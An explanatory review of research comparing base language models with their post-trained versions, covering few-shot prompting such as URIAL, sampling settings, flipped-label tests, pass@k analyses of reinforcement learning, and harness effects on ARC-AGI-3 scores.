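The plain examples nearly halved the length of the answers, presumably because the examples were short. Safety accounts for almost a third of URIAL's gain over the template. In one of URIAL's three examples, a user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the sample answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. One such answer in the prompt was apparently enough for Llama-2-7B to start producing others like it.

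The rise in factuality is more surprising, since three fixed examples can't contain the facts needed to answer hundreds of unrelated questions. Those facts must already have been in the weights, unless GPT-4 overrated the accuracy of polished answers. Lin and colleagues also found that a prefix as short as "Thank you for asking! The" could be enough for a base model to answer the question fluently.

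### How the software picks each token

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, showed that the way the software picks tokens from a model's probabilities matters a great deal for base models. Most programs have a setting called the temperature, $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each token to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

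At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token. Lin and colleagues had used a temperature of 0 and a penalty on repeated tokens. With the same settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 out of 10 on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants. URIAL raised the score only to 7.00.

Sampling can ruin a long answer even if the model rarely goes wrong. If each sampled token has a 1% chance of sending the text off course, a 200-token answer stays on course only $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ of the time. The repetition penalty also counters a common failing of base models, repeating the question. Post-trained Mistral scored about the same under every setting that Zhao and colleagues tried. A poor raw completion may therefore be due as much to the sampling as to the missing prompt.

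Lin and colleagues reported that prompting a strong base model with URIAL could match or beat post-training. Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models prompted with URIAL with their official post-trained versions. On the opening questions, two of the base models scored higher than their post-trained versions: Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. On the opening and follow-up questions combined, all nine scored lower. The base version of GPT-4, prompted with URIAL, scored 7.96 on opening questions but 5.04 on follow-ups.

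URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so they don't show how to handle a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Part of the gap between the base model and the post-trained models therefore came from the prompt's lack of follow-up examples.

Adding three more examples, found by search, narrowed the gap further. With all six, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on MT-Bench's opening questions, against 8.27 for its post-trained version. But the search picked whichever examples raised the MT-Bench score, so 7.81 probably overstates how well the prompt would do on other questions. Without such a search, adding more good examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

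### What the examples supply

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that examples in a prompt often help even when they don't show which answer goes with which input. They tested six models, including the base version of GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets in which the model chooses among fixed answers, such as whether a tweet is hateful. Giving the 16 examples in each prompt random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Scores were still higher than with no examples, so something other than the pairing must have helped.

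Min and colleagues changed the other ingredients one at a time. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups, so part of the benefit came from showing what kind of text to expect. Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points, so the list of possible answers mattered too. This second loss nearly disappeared when they ran the models in reverse, picking the label $y$ that made the input $x$ most probable,

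$$\arg\max_y\, p(x \mid y) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid x).$$

When the task is reversed, the model never has to produce a label, so a list of labels helps it little. The format also mattered, since even examples labeled with random words worked better than examples without labels.

Random labels could have little effect even on a model that uses the pairing of inputs and labels, although Min and colleagues took the small effect as a sign that the models barely used it. Suppose there are two labels, and each correctly labelled example multiplies the odds that the labels have their usual meaning, rather than the reverse, by four, while each wrongly labelled one divides those odds by four. Among 16 random labels, about eight will be right and eight wrong, so they cancel out and the model falls back on what it learned in training. If all 16 were wrong, the odds would fall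 by a factor of $4^{16}$, or about four billion. Labels that are always wrong are therefore a much better test than random ones. When Min and colleagues also tried this, the base model GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than without examples.

The pairing matters far more when the answers are free text. Zhao and colleagues altered URIAL's three examples in similar ways and scored two base models on the opening questions of MT-Bench.

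| Content of the three examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers from other questions of the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers from a different category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers without questions worked almost as well as correct pairs, so the examples helped mainly by showing what a good answer looks like. Mismatched answers, however, lowered scores considerably. A wrong label is still a permitted answer, but a recipe in reply to a coding question suggests that replies need not relate to the question. The base models evidently picked up this pattern too. When the answers to all six examples in the longer prompt were swapped with one another, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 2.13, on a scale that starts at 1.

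### Labels that contradict training

Always-wrong labels became a standard test a year later, when Jerry Wei and colleagues used them to compare models of different sizes in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). In each prompt, they labeled 16 positive reviews "negative" and 16 negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the examples would score far below the 50% expected from guessing.

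Small models mostly kept to the ordinary labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, but it is a post-trained model. Among base models, Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The base versions of GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, which means the examples stopped them from relying on the ordinary labels but didn't get them to use the flipped ones. Jerry Wei and colleagues also tried the labels "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to overcome. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did little better than guessing, and only the one with 540 billion did well.

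Model size explains part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, most of whose models had 13 billion weights or fewer. Pan and colleagues found that correct labels did little better than random ones with small models and eight examples, but that the gap widened as the models and prompts grew. The more recent *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning: Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels* (2025) extends the test to three labels by rotating them, so that "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction" and "contradiction" becomes "entailment".

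The newest results make it harder to say what a model of a given size can do. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of the OLMo3 base models saved at many points during pretraining. On film reviews with flipped labels, the small models consistently kept to the ordinary labels, while the large ones often followed the examples. But the large models could follow the examples at one point in training, stop at the next and start again later. Their scores with correct labels stayed steady.

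A related test shows how sharp these changes can be. The prompt contains three solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60 to solve. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the count will answer 4. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues describe this as hopping between the computations of a parrot and those of an intelligence. They suggest that shallow and general mechanisms compete for limited capacity, which resembles the competition between task recognition and task learning that Wang and colleagues found during pretraining. But counting upwards also fits all three examples, so the prompt is ambiguous. The model could presumably still subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens, because its scores on ordinary arithmetic problems were stable. The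 examples hid this ability, and a tester who saw only that prompt and that copy of the model would have concluded that it couldn't do simple sums.

### A hundred examples, and a request for steps

The models in these label tests had already learned to tell praise from complaint. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) uses prompts with up to 100 examples of artificial tasks, where stored knowledge helps much less. One task is to judge whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, and another is whether a list of moves joins two parts of a path through a maze. The paper tested four post-trained models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and versions of Mixtral and Phi-3.5, so the results apply to base models only indirectly.

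Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than most few-shot tests use. It rose most on the maze task, where the four models, given examples but no instructions, averaged 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Half of the test items had the answer yes, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The 9% score is far below that, and de Wynter reports that with two examples the models often answered in the wrong format, which counted as an error. Much of the rise from 9% must therefore have come from learning the answer format, and only the part above 50% is clear evidence of learning the task.

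With enough examples, the wording of the instructions hardly mattered. Prompts in which random words replaced the instructions started near zero but came close to the accuracy of sensible ones. De Wynter gives a reason for expecting this. If the examples $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are independent given the answer $Y$, and $s$ is the instruction, then

$$\log P(Y \mid s, e_1, \dots, e_k) = \log P(Y) + \log P(s \mid Y) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(e_i \mid Y) + \text{const.}$$

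The instruction contributes one term however long the prompt is, while the examples contribute $k$. With two examples, the instruction can easily determine the answer, but 100 examples will usually outweigh it.

Asking the models to reason in steps produced the best average score on four of the nine tasks. But when the task was to spot a fixed pattern in a string, prompts that asked for steps and gave five examples averaged 24%, while the best prompt averaged 94%. Since 24% is far below what guessing would score, many of those answers were probably in the wrong format. As test items became less like the examples, such as when mazes got larger, average accuracy fell almost three times as steeply with requests for steps as with instructions alone.

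A base model might react differently, because it has had no post-training on requests to reason. Wen and colleagues gave base models a well-known puzzle for which written steps should help. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then $x + (x + 1) = 1.10$ and $x = 0.05$, but most people first think of 10 cents. OLMo3-7B gave 10 cents a higher probability than 5 cents during most of its pretraining. But Wen and colleagues compared these probabilities straight after the question, before the model could write out the equation, so the result doesn't show whether it could solve the puzzle when asked for steps.

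De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but a weak one. This conclusion depends partly on a strict definition, under which a learner has learned a task only if it probably makes few errors on items from any distribution, including ones unlike the examples. Leslie Valiant's original definition, which de Wynter builds on, requires this only for the distribution that the examples came from. The models do much better by that standard, at least on the easier tasks. Simpler methods such as decision trees beat the models' average in about half the tasks, but they could train on 2,000 examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompt contained.

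### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A tester can evaluate a model without having it write an answer. For example, to find out whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, the tester can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". The tester can also ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that understood such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities with either method.

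Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions in a prompt. The tasks were predicting words, judging which of two words is more plausible, and judging grammar. Reading the probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Most of the six models had some instruction tuning, which should make questions easier to handle. A base model may well show a larger gap, though their results don't establish this.

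A model can rank the right answer first and still fail to state it, as the following example with invented probabilities shows. Hu and Levy's tests include the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 and "have" 0.0003, and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The correct sentence is then 100 times as probable as the incorrect one.

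Now the tester numbers the sentences, asks which is better English, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". Suppose the model produces these probabilities for the next token.

| Position of the correct sentence | "1" | "2" | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

If the software always takes the likeliest token, the model writes a line break in the first case, perhaps followed by another pair of sentences, and the tester marks it wrong. Comparing only "1" and "2" doesn't help, because the model prefers "2" in both orders and so is right half the time. Yet the order of the sentences does affect its preference. The odds of the correct number over the incorrect one are 0.24/0.30 = 0.8 in the first case and 0.40/0.16 = 2.5 in the second. Taking the geometric mean cancels the preference for "2":

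$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 2.5} \approx 1.4 .$$

The answers therefore give only weak evidence, at odds of 1.4 to 1, of a distinction that the sentence probabilities show at 100 to 1. A few solved examples might fix both problems by showing that a number should follow "Answer:" and that either number can be correct.

Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt can't prove that a model lacks particular linguistic knowledge. They have in mind studies such as one by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to judge unusual sentences and concluded that it didn't understand even common words.

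Comparing probabilities can also overstate a model's ability, because the tester supplies the alternatives. A model may rank "The archer released the arrow" above "The archer released the interview" even if "arrow" is far from its first choice. The probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so the method works best for pairs that differ in a single word. Testers can't always get the probabilities, either. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Someone who uses a chatbot gets only the written answer.

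Format demands can also distort comparisons between models, as *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) points out. Suppose a small and a large model both know the answers to 80% of the questions, but the small one manages the required format half the time and the large one 95% of the time. If knowing the answer and managing the format are independent, the models will score 40% and 76%, and the tester may conclude that the larger model knows more. Format demands can't fully explain the flipped-label results, since Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers directly and still found that small models kept to the ordinary labels.

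Researchers also differ in how they score answers in the wrong format. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* leaves them out, which keeps format from lowering the score but means that models may be scored on different questions. De Wynter counts them as errors, and found that leaving them out generally raised scores and made it hard to see how badly models did on unfamiliar items when asked to reason.

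## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

Base models generally fell short of their post-trained versions even with URIAL's examples in the prompt, and some of that gap may be impossible to close without changing the weights. To test this, researchers compare a base model with a tuned version of the same model, under conditions that allow each to perform well.

### Instruction tuning and few-shot prompts

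The argument about instruction tuning grew out of one about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Sheng Lu and colleagues replied in 2024 that in-context learning could explain many of these abilities, and that instruction-tuned models do not go far beyond their base models. Three of Lu's co-authors tested the second claim more widely in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They tuned the base versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B on 20,000 examples from FLAN, a collection of older datasets rewritten as instructions. They gave the base models solved examples and the tuned models only the instruction.

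The table shows some of the 21 tasks for Llama-2 13B, with scores out of 100.

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 33 | 34 | 37 | 81 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 50 | 52 | 51 | 62 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 50 | 51 | 82 | 82 |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 33 | 37 | 64 | 61 |
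| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25 | 1 | 58 | 51 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Tasks that were easy for the base model with examples tended to be easy for the tuned model too, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that this correlation is statistically significant. For Llama-2 13B, the rank correlation between their average scores is about 0.68 across the 21 tasks. Differences in guessing rates don't explain the correlation, which is still about 0.70 on the 14 multiple-choice tasks after subtracting the score for guessing. They conclude that instruction tuning does not create fundamentally new capabilities, and that pretraining limits tuned models much as it limits base models.

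Correlation is weak support for that conclusion because it doesn't measure how much tuning raised the scores. If the tuned model had scored 30 points higher than the base model on every task, the correlation would have been perfect.

On SNLI, the base model scored barely above chance even with examples in its prompt, while the tuned model scored 81. The tuning data included SNLI, so the gap may only reflect practice on that task. The tuning data did not include QNLI, though it did include similar tasks, and the tuned model still scored clearly above chance on QNLI, while the base model did not. Either tuning taught the model something that carried over to QNLI, or the base model already had the ability and the examples in its prompt failed to bring it out.

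The better evidence for their conclusion comes from six harder tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, including the last three in the table. The base model with examples scored slightly higher than the tuned model on all six. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues made prompts harder, such as by translating them into Scottish Gaelic, both kinds of model did badly. So light instruction tuning seems to add skill on tasks like the ones it covers. On other tasks, it seems to do roughly what a few examples in the prompt do. Each tuning run took only about eight hours on one graphics card, so the study provides little evidence about the much heavier post-training of current products.

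Base models are harder to compare with their post-trained versions on long documents. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *HELMET* that most benchmarks for long inputs assume an instruction-tuned model, so developers of base models relied instead on measuring how well a model predicts text or whether it can find one planted fact in a long document. HELMET includes solved examples in its prompts so that base models can be tested on most of its seven categories, with inputs of up to about 131,000 tokens. Across 59 models, Yen and colleagues found that success at finding planted facts did not reliably predict performance on realistic tasks such as summarising. A base model could therefore match its tuned version at finding planted facts and still be much worse at using a long document.

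### Many attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has caused a sharper dispute. It clearly raises scores in mathematics and programming, but people disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem.

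Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. It fails one attempt with probability $1-p$, and it fails $k$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one success in $k = 256$ attempts is $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994$. The same model would therefore nearly always fail a test that allowed one attempt and pass one that allowed 256.

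A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over its problems, so it depends on how a model's successes are spread across them. With 256 attempts, a model that has a 2% chance of solving each problem on every attempt scores 99.4%, while a model that always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the others still scores 2%.

Training can therefore raise the score for one attempt while lowering the score for many attempts. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second. Its average score for one attempt would rise from 16% to 45%, but its average score for 256 attempts would fall from 99.7% to 50%.

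Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. In mathematics, the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. Its prompt contained no solved examples, which if anything put it at a disadvantage. The results for programming and for questions about images were similar, but the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparisons don't show what a base model can do.

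Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On one set, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six.

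*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the conclusion on these grounds. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that reinforcement learning helps at every number of attempts by this measure. The hand checks are evidence against this, but they cover only about 30 problems per model.

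Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. They make an exception for distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the solutions contained methods that the smaller model rarely or never used.

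### Longer training

One reply is that the reinforcement learning in these tests was too short. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA paper, reported that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep it exploring, extended what it could solve. However, the model had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 before this training, so it was not strictly a base model.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL's models with their starting model question by question, often with thousands of attempts at each. The second ProRL version solved 48 questions that the starting model had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Most of the 48 were outside mathematics.

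Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If two models each solve a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 4,096 attempts. There is then a 23% chance that only the first model solves it, and the same chance that only the second does. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and losses were more than three times as common.

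Results vary widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead through the largest number of attempts tested. The claim that post-trained models are bounded by their base models is therefore too strong as a general rule, although Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every overall comparison.

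### Whether the curves really cross

Much of this argument relies on graphs in which the base model's curve crosses the trained model's. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, argues that many of these crossings could be noise. The scores for 100 and 101 attempts come from the same set of answers, so separate error bars at each point can't show that two curves cross. Yang accepts a crossing only if the trained model is ahead by a statistically reliable margin at some number of attempts and reliably behind at some larger number.

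Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. It no longer met it after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used. The other crossings may still be real. In Yang's simulations, a test of ProRL at the 16,000-token limit had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested.

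The token limit also matters, because an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, another trained model, had 12% of its answers cut off, and its starting model had 31%. The two models' curves didn't cross at that limit, but they did cross at 32,000 tokens on the same 1,000 problems.

Yang then tested four models at the higher limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. Both 1.5-billion-weight models did better than their starting models with one attempt but worse with more attempts. ProRL was 11.4 points ahead with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. Neither of the seven-billion-weight models showed a reliable loss.

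Reinforcement learning had opposite effects on two AIME problems that the starting model solved equally often, 14 times each in 128 attempts. ProRL, the trained model, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Training also made some hard problems easier, rather than simply favouring easy problems at their expense. Among problems that a starting model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, most of those that the trained models could still solve became several times easier. The losses at large numbers of attempts came from just 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting models could solve, which the trained models no longer solved at all.

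### Why training loses some problems and gains others

A training run usually samples only a few attempts per problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated $p$ is 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It also keeps shifting probability towards the solutions the model already prefers, which can make rare solutions to other problems rarer.

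The problems with room for improvement are those where every attempt failed, so the model has no success to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that rewards can help with these problems only when there is some outside structure, such as a graded sequence of tasks. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Penalising the common wrong answers presumably leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones.

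They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so a falling average can hide gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the losses in problems that the model can solve but rarely does. On these problems, the model may settle on a wrong approach during a short training run before it samples a correct one.

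*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that would explain how the same method could produce both Yue's findings and ProRL's. Under its assumptions, the curves cross if and only if training lowers the success rate on the hardest problems that the base model can still occasionally solve.

### Better sampling from the base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed one. They raise the probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescale, so that likely answers gain at the expense of unlikely ones:

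$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto p(\text{answer})^{\alpha} .$$

Lowering the temperature does something similar to one token at a time, but the result is different. In a small example adapted from theirs, the only possible answers are "ab", with probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb", with 0.28 each. With $\alpha = 2$, answers that start with "a" have a weight of $0.44^2 \approx 0.19$, and those that start with "b" have a weight of $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.16$. The sampler is therefore more likely to choose "a", which leads to the likeliest answer. A low temperature instead squares the probability of the first token, giving $0.44^2 \approx 0.19$ for "a" and $0.56^2 \approx 0.31$ for "b". This makes "b" more likely because two answers start with it, even though each is less likely than "ab".

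No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. Their program writes a draft, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and chooses which version to keep based on how probable each one is. They report that this nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and beat it on a programming test. One of their three models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was not a base model. The method is slow, but Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made it up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewriting where the model is least certain.

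Karan and Du's sampler did less well in a harder test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and compared the trained model with several ways of running the untrained one. On MATH500, the sampler raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, the sampler brought no consistent gain. It also raised the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%, so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have held it back.

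Zhang and colleagues then made the base model imitate parts of the trained one. The trained model began its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem", so they forced the base model to start with "Alright". In another condition, the base model wrote the solution, but they substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was about 4% of the time.

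| Method, on 120 AIME problems | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the base model's own favourite token at points of disagreement | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token at points of disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Starting an answer with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain from training, without any training. The rest is harder to get from a prompt because it depended on choices throughout the solution. Zhang and colleagues could find those choices only by consulting the trained model at every step, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce them.

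The 4% figure understates the contribution of training, since each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Solutions with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. But the base model could evidently carry out most of a solution once the few decisions it would have got wrong were made for it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining the models' internals. Training changed the final output probabilities but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

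### What post-training can cost

The best-documented drawback of post-training is that it makes a model's answers less varied. Among 16 answers to the same AIME problem, the base model in the "Alright" experiment used 15.6 different openings on average, and its trained version used 3.2. Extra training can reduce variety further with almost no benefit. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through its data, the last 15 passes raised its average score for one attempt on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered its score for 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

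Wu and colleagues found that after post-training, some models became less predictable from one token to the next while their final answers became more alike. Varied wording can therefore hide a loss of diversity in a model's answers.

Post-training may also make calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) stated that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and that post-training made it less so. That result covers only one model, and post-training has changed considerably since. More recent evidence is about agreement between answers, which people often use as a sign of confidence. On the problems that reinforcement learning had made unsolvable, Yang found that more than 99% of attempts finished normally and that they converged on the same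 wrong answer. A user who asked several times would have mistaken this agreement for certainty. The model still failed to recover most of these problems when it continued from the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model.

Some kinds of post-training avoid the loss of coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with either supervised tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for supervised tuning, but with 256 attempts it scored 55%, compared with 67%. Yang's own training runs from a smaller Qwen model gave the same ordering, with supervised tuning still ahead of the base model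 after 4,096 attempts. But supervised tuning isn't safer in general. In the translation study, it was the method that did worse on languages outside the training data.

### Base models that have read instructions

Base models are often no longer trained only on ordinary text, although all of these comparisons treat them as if they were. Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter stage on selected material. The Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model OLMo 2 (2025) lists a version of FLAN among the data for this stage, along with synthetic mathematics problems and worked solutions. The base version of OLMo 2 was therefore trained on the same kind of instructions that Bigoulaeva and colleagues used to instruction-tune Llama-2. The institute also included long written reasoning at this stage for OLMo 3.

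When developers don't publish their training data, outsiders have to infer what was in it from the model's behaviour. Qwen3-4B-Base sometimes began its AIME answers by continuing chat markers, and Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that "Alright" is a cue from Qwen3's training data. Yue and colleagues found long solutions in which a base model checked its own work, and took them as a sign that the model could already reason before reinforcement learning. If a model was trained on many such solutions late in pretraining, its ability to write them doesn't show that it could have learned to do so from ordinary web pages.

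This weakens the inference from "the base model could already do it" to "post-training of this kind adds nothing", because some of the same material may already have been used in pretraining. It also affects the experiments with prompts, since a base model that answers well after three polished examples may do so partly because it was trained on thousands of instructions in the last stage of pretraining. Copies of a model saved before that stage would allow a cleaner comparison, and they exist for open models such as OLMo.

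## What a base-model test says about a deployed system

Even a clean comparison between a base model and its post-trained version leaves out the deployed system's system prompt, reasoning budget, tools, safeguards, any memory of earlier work, and the harness (the software that feeds the model its inputs, manages its context and carries out its actions). A base-model test omits all of these at once, so a low score doesn't show which omission was responsible.

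The effects of the separate parts are easiest to see on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, because testers have run the same weights on it in several ways. The leading models on it are all post-trained. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* uses the category "Base LLMs" for models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, which were both post-trained.

### Games without instructions

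An agent, meaning a model that acts step by step, starts each game without knowing the rules or the aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls this one of the most significant hurdles. At every step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions. It has to act to find out which shapes are objects, what each action does and what counts as winning.

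People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch in March 2026, while the best AI model scored 0.37%. These figures aren't on the same scale, because the AI score measures efficiency as well as success. It counts only actions that change the state of the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. The formula for each level is

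$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. The human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

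In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games that it withholds from the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
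| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At high effort, the harness changed the score by 45 points.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. The model writes its own visible notes, and the harness carries them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises the older parts of a long conversation.

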